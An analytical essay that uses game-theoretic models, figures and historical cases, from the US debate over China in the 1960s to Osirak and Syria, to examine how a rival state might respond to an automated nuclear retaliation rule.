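A can respond by holding B responsible for its proxies, as Maass recommends for states that sponsor third parties. But if A blames B for everything that appears to come from its territory, other states and private groups have a reason to act in B's name. Baliga and colleagues criticize a similar proposal about cyberattacks because it would mean retaliating on weak evidence. In their model, a defender that can commit in advance should rely most on the clearest signals. If A ignores this advice when setting its rule, B may suffer retaliation for something it did not do, which makes complying less attractive.

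### Refusing to listen, and misleading A

Schelling observed that a threat has to reach its target. A racketeer, for example, cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Someone who expects a threat can therefore make himself unavailable or cut off communication, even if his reason is obvious. He can also appear too obstinate to heed a threat, so that threatening him looks pointless.

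All of this has to happen before the other side commits itself, so B must discourage A before the live date. In Schelling's words, it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat". Suppose B refuses to acknowledge the rule afterwards and convinces itself that the chance of retaliation is only 10 percent. It then expects to lose 4 by taking the whole strip at once, so it goes ahead. If the true chance is 50 percent, B's expected loss is really 20, and its disbelief has only made war more likely.

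B can make better use of the time before the live date by occupying the strip. Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to carry out the forbidden act before anyone could make the threat. Once B holds the strip, A has to use its rule to make B leave (compellence), which is harder than deterring an advance. Unlike an early strike, occupying the strip leaves A's system alone.

B can also mislead A while A is deciding what to demand. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that if a follower knows the leader is learning about it by watching its behavior, it has a reason to act like a different type of follower, so that the leader commits to a strategy suited to the wrong opponent. If B convinced A that it would lose only 20 from retaliation, A would limit its demand to 10 instead of 20.

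A follower can gain a lot from such deception. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes an earlier result on security games, in which the leader has to protect several targets with limited resources. Under mild assumptions, the follower does best by pretending that its interests are exactly opposed to the leader's, and the leader then gets no more than it could guarantee itself against any opponent. A leader who suspects deception can plan for it by choosing in advance a strategy for each type of follower it might seem to face. It is unclear how much of this applies to nuclear rivals, who learn about each other from a few crises and from intelligence.

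Once the rule is live, B also loses the option of helping its opponent out of the commitment, because a machine without an override cannot reinterpret a promise as a government can. Schelling noted that when a threat has failed but nobody has yet carried it out, both sides want to undo the commitment. One side can help by arguing that the breach was not really a breach, or by offering a face-saving interpretation. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet government described the American quarantine as piracy against Cuba, wording that Schelling thought was meant to loosen the earlier Soviet commitment to defend the island.

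### Secret interference

B might instead try to stop the rule from working by interfering with the command systems behind it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) conclude in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that such operations are better for "winning than warning". Nuclear states can usually reveal a good deal about their arsenals without weakening them, which helps others judge the balance of power. But if a state reveals its secret access to a rival's computers, the rival can close the security gap.

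The running example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose B believes it has secretly cut the chance of retaliation from 50 to 10 percent. B will now give up at most 4 to avoid retaliation, but A still believes B will give up as much as 20. A therefore insists on keeping the strip, and B defies the rule. A could have repaired the system or asked for less if it had known about the interference, but B has to keep it secret, so both sides enter the crisis expecting to do well.

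B may also be wrong to think it still has access. It cannot safely test this, and a change in A's equipment or procedures could have ended the access without B's knowledge. In that case B takes the strip believing its expected loss is 4 when it is actually 20. The interference might also provoke the response it was meant to prevent, if A designed the rule to treat a loss of communications as a sign of attack.

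If A discovered that its command systems had been compromised, the effects would be uncertain. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge the common worry that a state in this position may rush to use its weapons before it loses them. They also think it might make concessions, having learned that the balance of power is less favourable than it thought. They consider an undetected weakness more dangerous because the state has no reason to become cautious. With an automated rule, A could become more cautious only if it could still change the rule or its demand.

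### Making the rule less useful to A

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend replies that weaken A's reasons for automating. States could announce in advance that they will penalize anyone they find building an automated launch system, for example with economic sanctions. B would also suffer from the lost trade. If that loss were 4 and the sanctions had an even chance of making A abandon the rule, B's expected total loss would be 10, because it would still have to give up the strip half the time. B would lose slightly more by complying at once.

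Sanctions have the advantage that they can also penalize a bluff, since a state that falsely claims to have automated would face the same penalties as one that had. A state that automates in secret may avoid sanctions until it is detected, but a secret rule gives it no leverage. Schwartz and Horowitz also propose a treaty banning automated launch, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

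Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, the surest way for nuclear states to avoid an automated threat trap. Such forces ease B's fear that A could destroy its leaders and weapons in one blow, so B has less need to automate too. They also ensure that A will suffer terribly if its rule is ever triggered. That should make A more reluctant to build the rule, but it does not stop one already in operation. The advice is also incomplete as a defence against coercion. Schwartz and Horowitz say that secure forces reduce the incentive to automate "at least for defensive purposes", and a state that wants to seize territory may still be tempted to do so.

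Public opinion would probably support this kind of reply. In the British surveys, Schwartz and Horowitz found that an automated nuclear threat made citizens see Russia as more threatening than a vague warning did. The automated threat also raised support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. Because the comparison is with a vague warning, some of the effect may come from the explicit nuclear threat rather than from automation.

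### Which replies weaken the commitment

A reply by B weakens A's commitment if it reduces what A gains from the rule even when A knows about the reply. Slicing does this when the threshold is clear and the sensors are good, because A can see B taking the land but its weapon is no use against pieces that fall below the threshold. Sanctions, secure second-strike forces and taking the strip before the rule goes live can also work openly, and they give A a reason to demand less or abandon the project. Misleading A about B's limits can also reduce the demand, but only if the deception succeeds before A commits.

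Secret interference and disbelief after the live date mostly raise the danger, because A keeps making the same demand while B becomes more willing to defy it. False flags and proxies can spare B a particular act of retaliation, but they leave the rule in force and make retaliation more likely to hit the wrong country. Slicing also raises the danger once A responds with a random trap that is too weak to stop it.

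## When the rival strikes before the rule takes effect

Besides seizing disputed land, B can attack A's system before the rule takes effect, either by bombing command posts and sensor stations or by sabotage that A is sure to notice. In the running example, such a strike lowers B's payoff by 6 and has a 50% chance of stopping the rule from taking effect.

### Prevention and preemption

A *preemptive* attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that seems imminent, while a *preventive* attack is meant to forestall a shift in power that would leave the attacker worse off later, even if nobody is about to attack it. An early strike by B is mostly preventive. A is still building its system and need not be planning to fire at anyone. Once the system works, B can usually avoid retaliation by complying, but it strikes early because complying would mean giving up a lot.

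*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes declining states in the same way. Such a state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to give it a great deal of leverage.

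To explain preemption, Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Between states, no peaceful division of the stakes can last if the advantage of attacking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose A would win 70 percent of the time if it attacked first and 40 percent if B did. This advantage is worth 30 percent of the stakes. If war costs each side 10 percent, at least one of them will prefer to attack however the stakes are divided.

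Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had caused many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thought preventive motives were more common, and cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon did not think prevention alone explained 1914. Germany's fear of growing Russian power made it more willing to risk war, but German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

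The two motives can overlap. If B suspects that A will attack as soon as the finished system can shield A from retaliation, B's early strike is partly preemptive.

### The promise A cannot make

War is destructive, so both sides would normally prefer some settlement to fighting. A could promise never to demand much with its finished system, and B could leave the system alone in return. But A would have a strong incentive to break this promise after the live date, and no authority could enforce it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that preventive war, preemptive war and war over strategically valuable land can all arise from it. In each case, one side's power is about to grow by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

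In a simplified version of their model, A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 unit a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. B would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year to B and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to A. An even split is better for both, since it gives each side 0.5.

Now suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Fighting will then be worth 0.56 a year to A, so A will insist on at least that much, leaving B at most 0.44. If B cares mainly about the long run, it does better to fight now for 0.48. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.6, B could keep 0.52 and would accept the change.

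For patient states, B attacks in this model when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the share of the territory's value that war destroys. With d at 0.2, B attacks if Δ is above 0.25. If war would destroy half the value or more, no rise is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. Taken literally, this means that B would never start a preventive war that it expected to become an all-out nuclear war. It would have to believe that the fighting would stay limited.

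Automating retaliation makes A's existing threat believable. This changes A's bargaining position much as better chances in a war would, although it does not improve those chances. In the running example, the most A can demand rises from 2 under human control to 20 on the day the rule takes effect. Powell finds that the danger of war comes from shifts that are both large and rapid, and this one could happen in a day.

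Neither side misjudges the other in these models. B may strike even if it doesn't think A is greedy or reckless, so insisting that its intentions are peaceful would do A little good.

### When a strike is worth it

If B strikes early, its expected loss is k + (1 − s)D, provided it would comply with the rule if the strike failed. If it waits and complies, it loses D. Striking is therefore better when

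sD > k

The left side is the chance that the strike works multiplied by the demand it would spare B. With s at 0.5 and k at 6, B strikes if D is above 12, which is exactly what the disputed strip in the previous section was worth to B. At a demand of 16, B would lose 14 on average by striking and 16 by complying.

When D is above 20, B would otherwise defy the rule and lose 20 on average. It still prefers to strike, because striking lowers its expected loss to 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16. The table shows how the value of D at which B starts to prefer a strike depends on the other two numbers.

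| Chance that the strike works (s) | Cost of striking (k) = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | D above 12 | never | never |
| 0.5 | D above 6 | D above 12 | never |
| 0.75 | D above 4 | D above 8 | D above 16 |

"Never" means that B does better to wait, whatever A demands, because B can always limit its average loss to 20 by defying the rule.

The cost k includes the risk that A retaliates with the forces it already has. A 15 percent chance of retaliation, with a loss of 40 for B, would by itself account for a k of 6. If the chance were 25 percent, k would be at least 10, and B would not strike even if it had a 50 percent chance of success. An attack on the command system of a nuclear-armed state could easily carry that much risk.

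D in this calculation is what B expects A to demand after the live date, whatever A says beforehand. If A announced it would ask for only 8, and B believed it, B would not strike the project. But A will be able to get as much as 20 once the rule is live, and B will strike if it expects A to demand that much.

Fearon points out that a rising state can benefit from giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack on it. In the example, A could connect its rule to a smaller force, so that B would lose 24 instead of 40 from retaliation. Provided the limit was hard to reverse, A could then never demand more than 12, and B would gain nothing by striking.

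Automation might supply part of the missing commitment. A rule with an unchangeable list of forbidden acts restricts A's future demands as well as A's freedom not to retaliate. But B would need to examine the software to be sure of this, and A could still build a second system with a longer list.

### Rules that only defend

A purely defensive rule gives B much less reason to strike, because D is close to zero and B would gain almost nothing by destroying the rule. A rule that backs demands for territory may easily raise D above 12.

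A defensive rule can still provoke a strike if B thinks the rule might fire by mistake, with probability f. B then expects to lose D + fc by complying, so it strikes when s(D + fc) > k. If f is 0.1, B strikes when A demands more than 8, rather than more than 12 when f is 0. If f is above 0.3, B would strike even if A demanded nothing.

It also matters whether the rule would protect A if A started the war. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, compare missile defences with alliances whose members help each other only when attacked first. Missile defences reduce the harm from a surprise attack, but they also shield an aggressor from its victim's retaliation, which makes aggression more tempting. In their model, the alliances make peace easier to sustain when states fear a surprise attack and do no harm when they don't.

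By analogy, a rule that fires after any nuclear explosion on A's soil is closer to missile defence than to the alliance, because it would also fire if B were retaliating for a nuclear attack by A. It could therefore discourage B from retaliating at all. To work like the alliance, the rule would need a way to tell who attacked first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that even an alliance loses its advantage when outsiders cannot tell who did.

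### What A gives away by announcing the rule

A secret rule deters nobody, but if B learns of it early, B has time to attack before it takes effect. A would therefore like to reveal the system, with proof, only once it works.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyses this problem for military investments in general. When rivals can see an investment perfectly, large and rapid shifts in power do not lead to war, because the threat of a preventive attack discourages states from attempting them. In the running example, if A planned to demand 16, it would expect B to strike and might never start building. If A planned to demand only 8, and B could be sure of that, A could build openly.

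Secrecy changes this because a state that thinks it can escape detection may try to present its rival with a finished system, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on inconclusive evidence. Suppose B expects a demand of 20 if the project exists, but isn't sure that it does. A strike would reduce B's expected loss by 10 if the project exists and by nothing if it doesn't, but the strike itself would lose B 6 either way. B therefore strikes if it puts the chance of a project above 60 percent, and may end up attacking a country that doesn't have one.

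Denials help little. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, which summarizes this research, notes that Iran has always called its nuclear programme peaceful, and would do so even if the programme were meant to shift the balance of power. B may even treat secrecy as a bad sign, since a state that planned modest demands would have less to hide.

Proving that A's system is real can also be dangerous, because the details that would convince B may show B where to hit it. Fearon describes how Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan before their war of 1904 because Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan might have got better terms by explaining why it was stronger than it looked, but this could have given away its plan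 of attack.

A can reduce this problem by protecting the vulnerable parts before it announces anything. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret even after it was operating, and so gave up whatever deterrent effect a public announcement would have had.

### Fear, temptation and unequal strength

The commitment problem can cause war even when neither side fears a surprise attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study the role of that fear in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008). In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the first attack starts a lasting conflict. A group's *predatory* motive is what it would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Its *preemptive* motive is what it would gain by attacking, rather than being caught by surprise, when its opponent is about to attack.

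If both sides know exactly how much peace is worth to each of them, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel then assume that each side has slightly different information about the value of peace. Each must then wonder whether the other still thinks peace is worthwhile, and whether the other has the same doubts about it. They call this *strategic risk*. Even tiny differences in information make peace harder to sustain, because both motives now matter.

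The following invented payoffs show the effect. They are gains, so higher numbers are better.

| | Each of two equal rivals | Stronger state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting peace | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacking a peaceful opponent | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Both attack at once | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Being caught by surprise | −3 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| Advantage of peace over a surprise attack | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Preemptive motive | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

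Under strategic risk, peace can last only if the product of the two sides' advantages from peace exceeds the product of their preemptive motives. For the equal rivals, 3 × 3 = 9 is less than 5 × 5 = 25, so peace cannot last. Each would rather have peace than attack a peaceful opponent, but both are too afraid of a surprise attack. For the unequal pair, 1 × 8 = 8 is greater than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so peace can last. The stronger state would win no matter who attacked first, and the weaker one would gain little by attacking first.

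This works only up to a point, because if the stronger state could get 11 from a surprise attack, it would prefer that to peace even if it had no fear of being attacked. The weaker state must therefore keep enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that very destructive weapons on both sides can support peace, because striking first makes less difference when the destruction is nearly complete either way.

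A working retaliation rule could make both sides less likely to strike first. If A knows that its forces will retaliate even after an attack kills its leaders, it has less reason to fire first in a crisis, and B has less to gain from trying to destroy A's command. As long as B can still deter A, the period after the rule takes effect might be fairly safe from surprise attack.

The model takes each side's strength as given and leaves out bargaining. B might dislike the terms of a stable peace after the rule takes effect. The side that is falling behind therefore has a reason to attack while strength is becoming unequal, even though unequal strength can be stable once it exists.

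### The American debate about China

The closest historical parallels are attacks on unfinished nuclear weapons programmes, where the attacker also hopes to avoid living with a stronger rival. In the early 1960s, the United States considered such an attack on China. According to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), President Kennedy thought aloud about sending an unidentified aircraft to destroy the Chinese plants. American officials repeatedly sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but it was not interested. In December 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

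Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the most careful analysis. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the foreseeable future. China would probably remain cautious, because American weapons could reach it and its own could not reach the United States. He expected some political damage, since China's neighbours might feel pressure to accommodate it, but thought American assurances could limit this. In the running example, this means he thought D was small.

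In April 1964, Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. He saw benefits, including less pressure on India to build its own bomb. But American intelligence might have missed some of the targets, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. An unprovoked attack would also be politically damaging. Even if it succeeded, it would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground.

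The last point requires a change to the strike condition. If a successful strike saves B only a fraction g of the loss it fears, because A will rebuild, B strikes only when

sgD > k

With s at 0.5 and k at 6, a strike that saves B half the loss is worthwhile only if D is above 24. B would never strike, since it can limit its loss to 20 by defying the rule.

George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, argued in December 1964 that Johnson had underestimated the threat, because losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. By then the decision had largely been made. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, according to a memorandum in the document collection *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). They still hoped for joint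 action with Moscow, but it did not happen. The president was also campaigning for election and wanted no confrontation with China.

China's first bomb, tested on 16 October, contained enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. A site at Baotou that they had suspected of housing a plutonium reactor was actually a plant for nuclear fuel components. This supports Johnson's doubts about the targets. China's later behaviour also fits his forecast better than Kennedy's fears, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

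### Attacks that went ahead

Israel reached the opposite decision about Iraq, and in June 1981 its air force destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey written about 2012, Fuhrmann explains the attack largely by how threatened Israel felt. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. The strike also had a good chance of success, because Iraq's programme depended heavily on one reactor.

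Israeli planners also had reasons to hesitate. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli account of the strikes on Iraq and Syria, lists the danger of sanctions and of a wider war, and the possibility that a less drastic solution would appear if Israel waited. A hostile government might fall, or the great powers might step in. The running example leaves out the possibility that A could abandon its project without being attacked, which is a reason to wait.

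The strike worked as a military operation, but its longer-term effects were mixed. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam increased the programme's staff and funding tenfold. For the strike condition, this means g can be small, or even negative if the attack makes the target try harder.

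In 2007, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that was not yet operating. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he feared "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or public justification. Few leaders condemned Israel, so the political backlash was weaker than he had expected.

Fuhrmann also describes attacks that never happened. In the 1980s, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. India held back partly because it feared international condemnation. During the 1994 North Korean crisis, American officials were prepared to risk a war, but a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis.

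These cases suggest that all the terms in the condition matter, though perhaps not equally. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that attacks were more likely when a state expected its rival to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, but did not find that fear of retaliation or condemnation held states back. In the example, differences in D would then explain more than differences in k.

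Fuhrmann had noted that an attacker would probably need to destroy several sites in Iran, which made success less likely than in Iraq or Syria. Israel attacked Iran anyway in June 2025, which fits the finding that a strong sense of threat can outweigh poor odds. The opinion article *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025) warned that the attack might make an Iranian bomb inevitable, but it appeared only days after the attack began, so this was a prediction.

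B is probably less likely to strike A than the record suggests. Almost all the attacks were on countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. When the target did have them, states generally went no further than threats and plans. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear plants in 1969, but neither country attacked. A state that automates nuclear retaliation already has nuclear weapons, so k would be much higher than it was for Israel in 1981.

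### Software as a target

B would find the software for a retaliation rule harder to destroy than a nuclear programme, which needs large reactors or enrichment plants that take years to build. A could write the software in an ordinary office and keep copies in many places, so B would struggle to find it all and A could restore it from a backup. A might also finish it quickly, perhaps by adding a few instructions to a warning system it already uses, so the rule could take effect before B had agreed on what to do.

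All this makes an early strike less attractive. If B had only a 20 percent chance of stopping the rule, a strike costing 6 would be worthwhile only against demands above 30, so B would never attempt it. Sabotage through computer networks might cost much less. With k at 1 and the same 20 percent chance, it would be worthwhile against any demand above 5. But if A could restore the system so quickly that successful sabotage saved B only a quarter of its loss, even a demand of 20 would not justify the attempt.

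The system's physical parts are easier to find. It needs sensors, communication links and some connection to the launchers, which may take longer to replace than code. But many of these parts also serve the existing command system, so an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war. B would also have trouble telling a system that only advises commanders from one that can launch by itself, which makes B more likely to attack a harmless system, for the reasons Debs and Monteiro give.

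In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could threaten to disable a rival's AI projects, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on data centres, to deter it from seeking dominance through advanced AI. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic. It draws on Fearon's argument to conclude that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops AI far more capable than humans, chiefly because that state could not credibly promise to share the benefits.

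The two views differ mainly over whether the threat alone would be enough. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that it could be, if rivals could see each other's projects clearly. Critics of the proposal, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that rivals could tell when a project had gone too far, and point out that sabotage might only delay it. Both objections are stronger for a retaliation rule. Training the most advanced AI takes enormous, visible data centres, but a program that checks a few sensors against a list of forbidden acts could run on a handful of ordinary computers.

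## When the rival automates in reply

Kahn expected the Soviet Union to answer an American doomsday machine by building one too. The running example assumes such a reply frees B from A's demand. This is true only under certain conditions, and the most important is timing.

### Why a late reply fails

Suppose A's rule is already active and fires with probability 0.5 if B's troops enter the disputed strip. B then builds a system that sends its troops in automatically and that nobody can countermand. This commitment could help B only by changing what A does, but A has nothing left to decide. The rule is just as likely to fire as it would be if B's leaders had ordered the troops in themselves. B's expected loss from defying the rule is therefore still 20, plus the cost of building the system.

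If A kept a way to switch its rule off, then A never gave up control, and B's late commitment might still work because A would have to choose between using the switch and going to war.

B does much better if it finishes first. A is then still writing its list of forbidden acts, and if it includes the strip, B is already bound to set off the machine A is building. A therefore does better to leave the strip off. Likewise, a firm in the laboratory market that learns its rival is bound to produce the leader's 12 units does best to act as a follower, even if it had meant to lead.

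If both rules take effect on the same day, B escapes the demand only if A can learn of B's rule while A can still change its own. Otherwise, the two governments discover that their rules are incompatible only after it is too late for either to back down.

B could instead build a rule that only protects its own retaliation, for example by returning fire if a nuclear attack kills its leaders. Such a rule never requires B to do anything A has forbidden, so it doesn't conflict with A's rule even if B finishes late. It removes any leverage A had from the hope of destroying B's command before B could respond. It is less useful against a rule that A cannot switch off. A may regret building a machine that will now lead to A's destruction, but the machine will still fire if B takes the strip, so B still has to choose between complying and defying.

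B could commit itself in reply without a machine, by delegating launch authority to military commanders. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this with nuclear weapons in various circumstances. B could probably delegate faster than it could build an automated system, so it might have time even in a short window. It would then risk an officer starting a war on his own initiative.

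### When copying pays

If B is sure to finish in time, its expected loss from automating, m + rc, is 7 when the loss from copying is low (m = 3) and 19 when it is high (m = 15). The table compares these losses with those from B's other choices.

| Demand (D) | Comply | Defy | Strike early | Automate, cheap | Automate, dear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 8.5 | 7 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
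| 16 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 19 |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 16 | 7 | 19 |

A rival that can automate cheaply complies with demands of up to 7 and automates if the demand is larger. It never strikes, because whenever striking is better than complying, automating is better still. A rival that finds automating expensive complies with demands of up to 12 and strikes early if the demand is larger. It never automates, because a strike limits its expected loss to 16. If A's system were impossible to hit, this rival would comply with demands of up to 19 and automate above that.

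Between these two cases, B never needs to strike if it can copy for 8 or less. If m is 10, B strikes when D is between 12 and 16 and automates when D is above 16. B's ability to copy can therefore spare A an attack, but A then faces a rival whose retaliation is also automated.

The cost to B of copying A's system is hard to estimate. Once A has shown that such a system is possible, B can probably write similar software easily, but it also needs reliable sensors and communication links that survive an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states have the most to fear from a first strike, but they may also have the worst warning systems, which would raise both m and the risk of an accident.

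B may not know whether it will finish automating in time. Suppose it loses 3 at the start and complies with A's demand if it finishes too late. With an even chance of finishing in time, automating beats complying only when D is above 10. With a one-in-four chance, the threshold rises to 16, but B already prefers to strike when D is above 12. A can therefore provoke an attack by hurrying, because a rival that would have copied A's system given more time may bomb it instead, if it still has time to.

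### How two rules can set each other off

The 10 percent risk of accidental war in the example is roughly the combined risk from two independent systems that each have a 5 percent chance of firing by mistake. The risk could be higher if the systems react to each other. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines armies that put fleets of drones in charge of their borders and hard-code the "red lines" that trigger escalation. One violation triggers an automated response, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a global war. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is, but the mechanism does not depend on drones.

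Suppose each side's system also has a 20 percent chance of a minor false alarm that makes it move missiles out of their shelters. If people were deciding how the other side responds, they would probably telephone to protest. If an automated rule decides instead, and has a one-in-four chance of treating the movement as the start of an attack, the total risk of accidental war rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent, and B's expected loss from cheap copying rises from 7 to about 10. If the total risk were above 22.5 percent, B would strike early at lower demands than those at which it would copy.

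The two governments could reduce this danger by comparing their lists and removing the entries that trigger each other. But each would have to reveal more about its rule than it might like, including which acts the rule does not cover.

### Chicken and Stag Hunt

In the example, B's decision to automate depends on the cost of copying A and on what A demands. Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* if a player is less inclined to be tough when it expects the other to be tough, and *strategic complements* if it is more inclined.

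The standard game with substitutes is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who is certain the other will not swerve does best to swerve. The standard game with complements is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects his partner to chase a hare does best to chase one too.

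The equal rivals in the earlier example of strategic risk, who preferred peace but feared a surprise attack, were in this kind of Stag Hunt.

Baliga and Sjöström use the cost of a conflict and the advantage of moving first to determine which kind of game two states are playing. The table applies their model of divided territory, with the same square root function and equal starting shares as before. It shows what a player gains by challenging instead of holding back, before subtracting its own cost of challenging.

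| Cost of conflict (φ) | Lone challenger's chance of winning (σ) | Gain if the opponent holds back | Gain if the opponent challenges | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Substitutes |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.35 | Complements |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.10 | Substitutes |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.29 | −1.50 | Substitutes |

The second row is the only one in which a player has more reason to challenge if its opponent also challenges. Conflict does little damage there, and a player that held back would have to concede nearly everything, so it prefers to fight. A large first-mover advantage also makes it more rewarding to challenge a peaceful opponent, but the fear of loss outweighs this because losing land hurts a player more than gaining it helps.

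With the square root function, the game has substitutes whenever φ is above about 0.21, however large the advantage of moving first. Below that, it has complements only if a lone challenger would win more than about three-quarters of fights. Baliga and Sjöström add that the game would surely have substitutes if the territory were more or less indivisible, for instance if national prestige depended on holding all of it.

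A nuclear war belongs with the last row, or far beyond it, so the game is Chicken in the model. If B is certain that A has committed itself, B should hold back. Aggression in Chicken comes from a lack of fear, and Baliga and Sjöström think this fits the view of the Cold War as a series of Chicken games.

The prediction depends on the model's assumption that a player that holds back can always avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if players instead feared a surprise attack that led straight to conflict, a high cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage could make their actions strategic complements. A's toughness should therefore make B softer if B believes that A's rule backs a demand for the strip and that complying will keep it safe. But if B believes that the rule is cover for a first strike, or that it may fire by mistake, B has reason to protect its own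 retaliation by automating it.

The British public showed greater support for military spending after reading an automated threat. This looks more like the stag hunt, where fear of the other player leads a player to defect, than like chicken, where it leads a player to back down. However, the surveys did not ask whether Britain should automate its own weapons.

A government that misjudges which game it is playing may choose the wrong remedy. Baliga and Sjöström describe how many people in Germany and Britain before 1914 believed that attack had the advantage, although trench warfare had made defence dominant. If A thinks it is playing Chicken, it will automate to frighten B into giving way, but if B is acting out of fear, B will automate too.

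In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that when actions are complements, talks between the two sides may restore trust, but outside extremists can start a conflict by sending messages that increase fear. When actions are substitutes, extremists cannot do this, but outside pacifists can prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down. Reassurance from A would therefore be most useful when B is copying A out of fear.

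### Choosing when to move

The example so far has assumed that A moves first. If moving first is valuable, B should want to do so too. In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) studied what happens when the players choose when to move.

In one version of their game, two firms announce at the same time whether they will produce early or late, then produce at the times they announced. With the market from the earlier experiments, the profits are as follows, with A's first.

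| | B produces early | B produces late |
|---|---|---|
| A produces early | 64, 64 | 72, 36 |
| A produces late | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

Each firm does better by producing early, whatever the other does, so both produce early and neither leads. Similarly, if A and B could watch each other's projects and worked equally fast, B would start as soon as A did, and A would gain no lead from having the idea first.

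In the other version, a firm can fix its quantity early without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or it can wait to see what the rival does. One firm may lead with 12 units while the other waits and produces 6, but the theory doesn't determine which of two identical firms leads. If both lead with 12 units, the price falls to 6, the cost of making a unit, and neither makes a profit. This version is closer to two secret retaliation projects, though the harm if both sides commit early would be far worse than lost profit.

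Firms hurry to move first partly because they are choosing quantities. When they choose prices instead, their actions are usually complements, and a firm may earn more by letting its rival set a price first and then undercutting it slightly.

Laboratory evidence gives only weak support to the idea of a rush to lead. Huck, Müller and Normann tested the game with unseen commitments in *To Commit or Not to Commit* (2002). Theory predicted one leader and one follower, but this outcome was extremely rare. Players often chose the quantities of the simultaneous game, and sometimes they colluded. In *Playing Cournot Although They Shouldn't* (2005), Fonseca, Huck and Normann made one firm more efficient, which in theory should make it the leader, but simultaneous play remained common.

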